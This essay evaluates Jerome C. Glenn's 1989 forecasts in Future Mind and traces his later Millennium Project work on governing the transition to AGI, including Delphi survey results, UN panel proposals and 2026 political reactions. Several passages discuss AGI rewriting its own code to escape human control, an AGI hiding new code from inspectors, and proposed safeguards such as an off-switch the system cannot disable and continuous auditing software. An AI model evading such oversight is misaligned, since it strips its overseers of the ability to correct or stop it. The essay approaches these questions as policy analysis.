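Power politics continued after the Politburo ended. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and has hinted at using nuclear weapons, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026. These events don't prove the passage right, because Glenn blamed a particular institution.

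### Information warfare and the 2030 timeline

*Jerome C. Glenn on the Sate of the Future* (Danaylov, 2012) includes a biography that credits Glenn with writing about information warfare in the book. The subject has grown in importance since then. Before the 2016 US election, for example, Russian operatives posed as Americans on social media. But the biography gives no details of what Glenn expected to happen, who would do it or when, so it isn't evidence of a forecast. Subjects also usually supply this sort of line themselves. Glenn's 2015 article describes a specific danger, the hacking of minds connected to networks, but nothing shows that he had described it in 1989.

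The other claim is a date for the merger of people and technology, which slides for Glenn's later talks show on a timeline from 1985 to 2030. Nothing from 1986 to 1990 supports treating 2030 as the book's own deadline, and the subtitle's time frame runs to 2100. But 2030 is the only date close enough to check soon, with about four years left. The merger will almost certainly not happen by then if it requires implants in most people, though Glenn could already claim it has happened if everyday reliance on phones and AI assistants is enough.

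### Whether the book warned about losing control of AI

Slaughter's review, the summaries at organism.earth and the catalog entries don't mention the possibility of AI escaping human control, but they cover too little of the book to show whether Glenn discussed it. The idea was available to him, since the mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 about machines that design ever better machines. The Open Library record for *Future mind* points to a scan at the Internet Archive and notes that the book has an index, so readers can check. Glenn's first dated warning on record is in the 2015 article, which is too late to count as a 1989 forecast.

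### Verdicts

| Forecast | Where and when | Position in late 2026 | Could it have failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are becoming cyborgs | Book, p. 103; no date | Right about medical repair; healthy people are not taking brain implants in any number | Hardly, because "becoming" has no end point |
| Surroundings will seem to be conscious partners | 1986 essay; 1989 article, within about a generation | Largely right for devices people talk to; most surroundings are unchanged | Yes |
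| Electronics simulates the best of human consciousness | Book, p. 2; no date | Right about intelligent behavior; consciousness is disputed | Only if "simulate" means matching abilities |
| The Politburo threatens to doom the world to brinkmanship | Book, p. 199; no date | Wrong about the Politburo, which was gone by the end of 1991 | Yes |
| Information warfare | Book, according to later biographies | No specific prediction on record | No |
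| Most people and intelligent technology form one whole | Book, pp. 6–7; "21st century" | Undecided | Too vague to fail without a test for "interrelated" |

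## From conscious-technology to the governance of AGI

Glenn's 2015 article for the World Economic Forum restates the idea of conscious-technology and lists four dangers, each of which arises from something the theory welcomes. Intelligent surroundings need AI, and an AI that could rewrite its own code, using feedback from sensors around the world, might become more intelligent "from moment to moment" and evolve beyond human control, for better or worse. Enhanced minds would fill the world with geniuses, any one of whom might be able to make and use a weapon of mass destruction. Glenn calls this threat SIMAD, for "Single Individual MAssively Destructive". Governments have imperfect ways of monitoring states and groups, but a person working alone is much harder to detect.

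Hackers might get into brains connected to networks, and Glenn feared that such warfare would spread paranoia. Automation could also take over the work of drivers, nurses, lawyers and researchers and cause mass unemployment. Glenn recommended exploring scenarios but proposed no law or institution. He posed most of the dangers as questions, such as what structures could prevent a SIMAD.

All four dangers return in Glenn's work on governing AI, but two of them no longer involve cyborgs. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, he gives the example of MegaSyn, a program for designing medicines. When its developers tested whether it could design poisons instead, it listed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours. Someone who wants to kill on a large scale may therefore need good software more than an enhanced brain. The danger of hacked minds has become the danger of information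 warfare, which needs only screens. Glenn defines it as manipulating information people trust, without their knowledge, so that they decide against their own interests. Self-rewriting AI, previously one danger among four, is now central to his argument.

### Why the starting conditions matter

Glenn wrote The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* in February 2023 under contract to the European Commission, according to the paper itself. The Millennium Project also submitted it to the United Nations for the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology, which is why the paper is on a UN website even though it repeatedly makes recommendations to the European Union.

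The paper sorts AI into three kinds. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) serves limited purposes, such as diagnosing illness or driving a car. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could solve new problems about as well as people can and edit its own code to become more capable. People would still set its goals. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would set its own goals, independently of human awareness or understanding.

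Glenn assumes that ASI will probably develop out of AGI, though nobody knows whether this would take moments or years, or whether it would happen at all. Because it could happen without anyone noticing, people can't count on regulating ASI directly. They can only influence it earlier, through the "initial conditions" of AGI, the values and controls that developers build in from the start. Glenn's list includes an off-switch that the system can't disable, a log like an aircraft's flight recorder, human supervision of self-replication, and the ability to distinguish how people act from how they should act.

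Governments and companies are racing to build AGI, and a developer in a hurry may skip the safeguards. One careless project could produce a destructive ASI, so the conditions have to apply everywhere, which requires an international agreement and a way to enforce it. In one of Glenn's scenarios, a treaty authorizes Interpol to freeze any AGI that is unlicensed or that fails an audit and doesn't shut itself down. Auditing software would have to run alongside the AGI all the time, because an annual inspection would be useless for a system that rewrites itself every day.

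Glenn's argument is weakest at the step from AGI to ASI, because a system that can rewrite its own code may also be able to rewrite the conditions its developers gave it. Glenn sees the problem and asks whether anyone could inspect an AGI that hides its newly written code, but he doesn't answer. He also writes in the abstract that initial conditions "will determine" whether ASI benefits humanity, but later that they "determine or at least influence" this. The weaker claim is much easier to defend and still gives a reason to act.

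Glenn compares seven ways to organize the governance of AGI. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would be easy to understand but probably too static. Another option is an International Science and Technology Organization (ISTO), an online system that would pool the world's knowledge in real time and rely on "governance by information power". Presumably governments and buyers would avoid an AGI once they could see it was unsafe.

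This model is the closest in spirit to conscious-technology, since it expects better-connected minds to make better decisions. In 2015 Glenn hoped that collective intelligence systems would vastly improve government, but he now doubts that this model would be enough. He writes that information could help people choose and use an AGI, but there is no proof that it could govern how AGI evolves. Slides from The Millennium Project (2023) still listed ISTO in December 2023, with the same doubt.

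### The three-phase study

The Millennium Project tested these ideas on other people. It says it was founded in 1996 and has more than 70 "nodes", groups of institutions and individuals around the world who recruit participants for its studies (The Millennium Project, 2026). Its AGI study has three phases.

The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) collects the views of 55 AGI experts and public figures on 22 questions, from how AGI might emerge to whether it should have rights. The 55 came from the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Canada, the European Union and Russia. Researchers interviewed some of them, received written answers from others and took the views of the rest from statements already online. Nobody had to address every question. The Millennium Project's *New Book Addresses Critical Challenges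 of Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a press release, names Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Bill Gates as people who "responded to 22 critical questions", which probably overstates their part.

The experts disagreed widely about timing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was possible within a few years, maybe a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had previously estimated 20 to 50 years but now estimated 20 or less and would not rule out five. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expected the missing ideas to take at least a decade and thought making them work at full scale might take another. They also disagreed about the route. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wanted developers to abandon generative models, the kind behind ChatGPT, as a path to AGI.

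For the second phase, the project used a Real-Time Delphi, an online survey in which participants see the group's answers and can revise their own until the deadline. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in between November 15 and December 31, 2023, and that 229 of them answered at least one question. According to later summaries on the project's website, about 335 people assessed the proposals, although roughly a third of those who signed in answered no questions. Nodes and personal contacts recruited the panel, so its ratings can't be taken as representative of expert opinion in general.

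Panelists scored possible design features for a UN agency from 1 to 10. The most popular was a way for people, or the system itself, to shut down an AGI that breaks its operating rules, which 70% scored 9 or 10. Continuous auditing by software inside the AGI came last of the seven features on the first list, at 29%. Even so, the report recommends it to developers, and Glenn's whole enforcement scheme depends on it. One panelist objected that built-in software would do little to stop people who ignore treaties. Another warned that attackers could exploit an off-switch.

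The panel also rated five models of global governance:

| Model | Share rating its effectiveness high or very high |
|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, universities and other groups, assisted by narrow AI systems | 51% |
| A UN AGI agency that leaves some tasks to existing international bodies | 47% |
| AGI that emerges from many developers and that nobody owns | 45% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centers | 42% |
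| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for ANI and AGI | 41% |

Only ten points separate the first and last of the five models, which did not include ISTO. The third-place model is close to the opposite of a UN agency. The panel mostly agreed that governance should be both national and global but did not settle what it should look like.

The third phase is a set of scenarios running to 2035, published in August 2026 in *Future AI–AGI: Issues, Governance, Scenarios*, a 169-page report that also covers the first two phases. Five people, including Glenn and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, each wrote one scenario. *Insights on AGI at the XVI HSE International Academic Conference* (Di Berardo, 2026) summarizes them. In "Humanity Gets Lucky", countries cooperate early, and in "UN AGI Governance", the United Nations leads a system with several levels. "ASI Awakens" follows decentralized development,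 "Robotto-san Becomes Prime Minister" involves rights for AI, and in "Too Little, Too Late", the institutions fail. The scenarios describe possible outcomes, and the summary doesn't give their probabilities.

### The UN panel and the 2025 book

The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* reports that the study led the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly to ask Glenn to form and chair a panel on AGI. The Council consists of former presidents of the Assembly, so it can advise governments but not commit them. The nine panelists served in a personal capacity and included Russell, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Lan Xue, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance.

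David Wood, a futurist who helped write the 22 questions, reproduces much of the panel's May 2025 report in *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI*, on his blog, dw2 (2025). The panel warned of six outcomes, including irreversible loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction, extreme concentration of power, and the loss of AGI's benefits if nobody manages it properly. It recommended an observatory to track progress and give early warnings, an international certification system, a UN framework convention, and a study of whether a UN agency is feasible. These proposals are more modest than Glenn's 2023 scenario, in which Interpol could already freeze an AGI, but governments might agree to a feasibility study.

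*Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2025), a 200-page book from the academic publisher De Gruyter, appeared three months later. Most of it presents the experts' answers and the Delphi results. A scenario for the economy of 2050 and a set of recommendations follow. Wood, a friend of Glenn's, notes on dw2 that the book contains many contradictory suggestions, as one would expect with so many contributors. He sees Glenn's own influence in the insistence that discussions of today's AI must not crowd out discussion of AGI.

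### Three possible links to the earlier idea

Glenn does not present this work as a sequel to *Future Mind*. The 2023 paper mentions neither the book nor the term "conscious-technology" in its main text or its 44 notes, though the notes cite two of his later publications. The term is also absent from the chapter titles of the 2025 book and from the press releases for either volume, but the volumes themselves may mention it in passing. Continuity with *Future Mind* therefore has to be judged theme by theme.

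The 2023 paper most closely resembles conscious-technology in "AGI Merger with Humanity", one of its three scenarios. People develop AGI while narrow AI is already in or on their bodies, so the two evolve together. Glenn sums up the motive as "If you can't beat them, join them." His examples are Neuralink's implant and the stentrode, an electrode that doctors insert through a blood vessel without opening the skull. The stentrode has let patients manage their email. Human thought and AGI might then "merge or become a continuum", nearly the same phrase Glenn used in 2015 for people and their technology.

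But the merger, which was originally supposed to lead to enlightenment, is now a safety measure, a way to try out the partnership in enough situations that ASI turns out well. Conscious-technology also needed most people to take part, but Glenn now writes that even a majority is unnecessary. None of the paper's nine recommendations concerns implants. The scenario also does not explain how a brain would keep up with an AGI that improves "faster and faster than humans", a problem Moravec raised in objecting to cyborgs in the 1980s.

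The self-actualization economy is a more plausible link, at least from 2015 onward, because Glenn carries the idea from one work to the next. In such an economy, machines do the necessary work and people are free to develop themselves. In the 2015 article, Glenn wrote that opportunities for self-actualization "could abound" in a conscious-technology civilization. In the 2023 paper, he compares a city's narrow AI systems to the parts of the nervous system that run the body without conscious effort and leave the mind free to create. He also cites "If Humans Were Free", a scenario the Millennium Project published in 2020. A version of that scenario makes up Part 3 of the 2025 book, now with AGI as the technology that makes it possible. In a short essay for Elon University in November 2023, Glenn hoped that the transition to such an economy would have begun by 2040.

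With the idea of a self-actualization economy, Glenn responds to the fear of mass unemployment by treating the end of necessary work as a liberation. He argues that AGI will differ from earlier revolutions, which created more jobs than they destroyed, partly because machines will learn how people do their work "and then do it better". His sequence still runs from the agricultural to the industrial to the information age, as in the slides about four ages, but AGI has replaced conscious-technology as the fourth. People would welcome freedom from work only if they still had an income, and the 2025 book includes a section on new sources of income. No source from 1986 to 1990 shows that the self-actualization economy was already in *Future Mind*.

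Shared meaning is the third candidate. In 2015 Glenn wanted a "perceptual glue" for a global civilization, and the Millennium Project is now studying how AGI might affect "social coherence" by 2035. Di Berardo (2026) explains in *Deadline extended* that a world is coherent if people share enough of a "common narrative" to feel part of one humanity. The announcement compares this to an opera, whose different parts make one performance, much as Glenn once compared a city to a musician's performance.

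The resemblance is strong, but the announcement doesn't mention the earlier phrase, and the role of technology has partly reversed. Glenn's unifying story was about technology and consciousness improving each other. The new study is motivated by the worry that AI may make people's perceptions of reality diverge, and it examines how to make AGI help instead. It also states that coherence does not require "uniformity, or sameness", which partly answers Slaughter's criticism that Glenn had missed the lure of totalitarianism. It is still unclear who would write the common narrative. The survey stays open until December 31, 2026, so there are no results yet.

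### The case against global governance

Most objections to Glenn's program concern whether it could work. Some Delphi panelists pointed out that the UN had failed to stop nuclear proliferation or to enforce pledges on greenhouse gases, and asked why AGI would be different. The Millennium Project replies that some form of global governance will be necessary because most of the panel saw unregulated AGI as a threat to everyone's existence. This gives governments a reason to want global governance, but doesn't show that they could make it work.

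The system would have to keep pace with AGI, apply everywhere and exist before AGI does, and Glenn admits that these requirements together seem impossible. He answers that people once thought the same of flight and of landing on the moon, and that without governance the outcome is left to chance. The comparison is weak because the United States didn't need the Soviet Union's agreement to land on the moon. His other precedent, the nuclear agreements of the Cold War, is better, since rivals accepted limits while still competing. But inspectors can count missiles more easily than copies of a program. This counts in favor of supervising chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make, even though the panel ranked that model fourth.

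The political objection became much more serious on September 22, 2026, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". Earlier that day, Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

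Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China supported them. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were due to brief the Security Council the next day and ask for nearly the opposite of what Trump wanted. This weakens the claim that oversight is something outsiders want to impose on the industry.

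In 2023 Glenn had answered the charge that such rules would stifle growth by arguing that they would take ten years or more to negotiate and set up internationally, too long to block the development of AGI. This undercuts his own program, because he also insists that the rules must be in place before AGI exists. By 2024 the Millennium Project was reporting that many experts expected AGI in three to five years. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed, though AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition. Glenn himself said in a July 2026 interview that there were already signs of emerging ASI, according to *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* (Di Berardo, 2026).

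A treaty without the United States would also not meet Glenn's requirement that the rules apply everywhere. In 2023 he suggested that the EU write its own text first to speed up agreement among the rest, but that would not bind the leading American companies outside Europe. In the same July interview he spoke of quiet moves toward an agreement between the United States and China. Such a deal could cover the two leading countries without involving the UN, and Roytburg reports that Trump and Xi Jinping were expected to discuss AI soon after the speech.

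On dw2, Wood blames the obstacles on human failings that go deeper than any one government, including tribal loyalty, overconfidence, rewards for short-term thinking and a fatalism that stops people from acting while they still can. He has also moved away from Glenn's approach. He thinks governance may be too slow to keep up with AI, so he would rather pause any development that could lead to self-improving AGI until people can be confident that it will be beneficial. He put the chance of a pause at about two-thirds, while one commenter put it at 1%.

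A pause would also need verification and the consent of rivals, so it shares most of the problems that Glenn's treaty faces. Wood's main reason for hope is that fear of nuclear winter helped change the minds of American and Soviet leaders in the 1980s. That precedent applies only if leaders believe the warning. Trump told the General Assembly that the people now predicting that AI would "kill us all" were the same ones who had warned about global warming.
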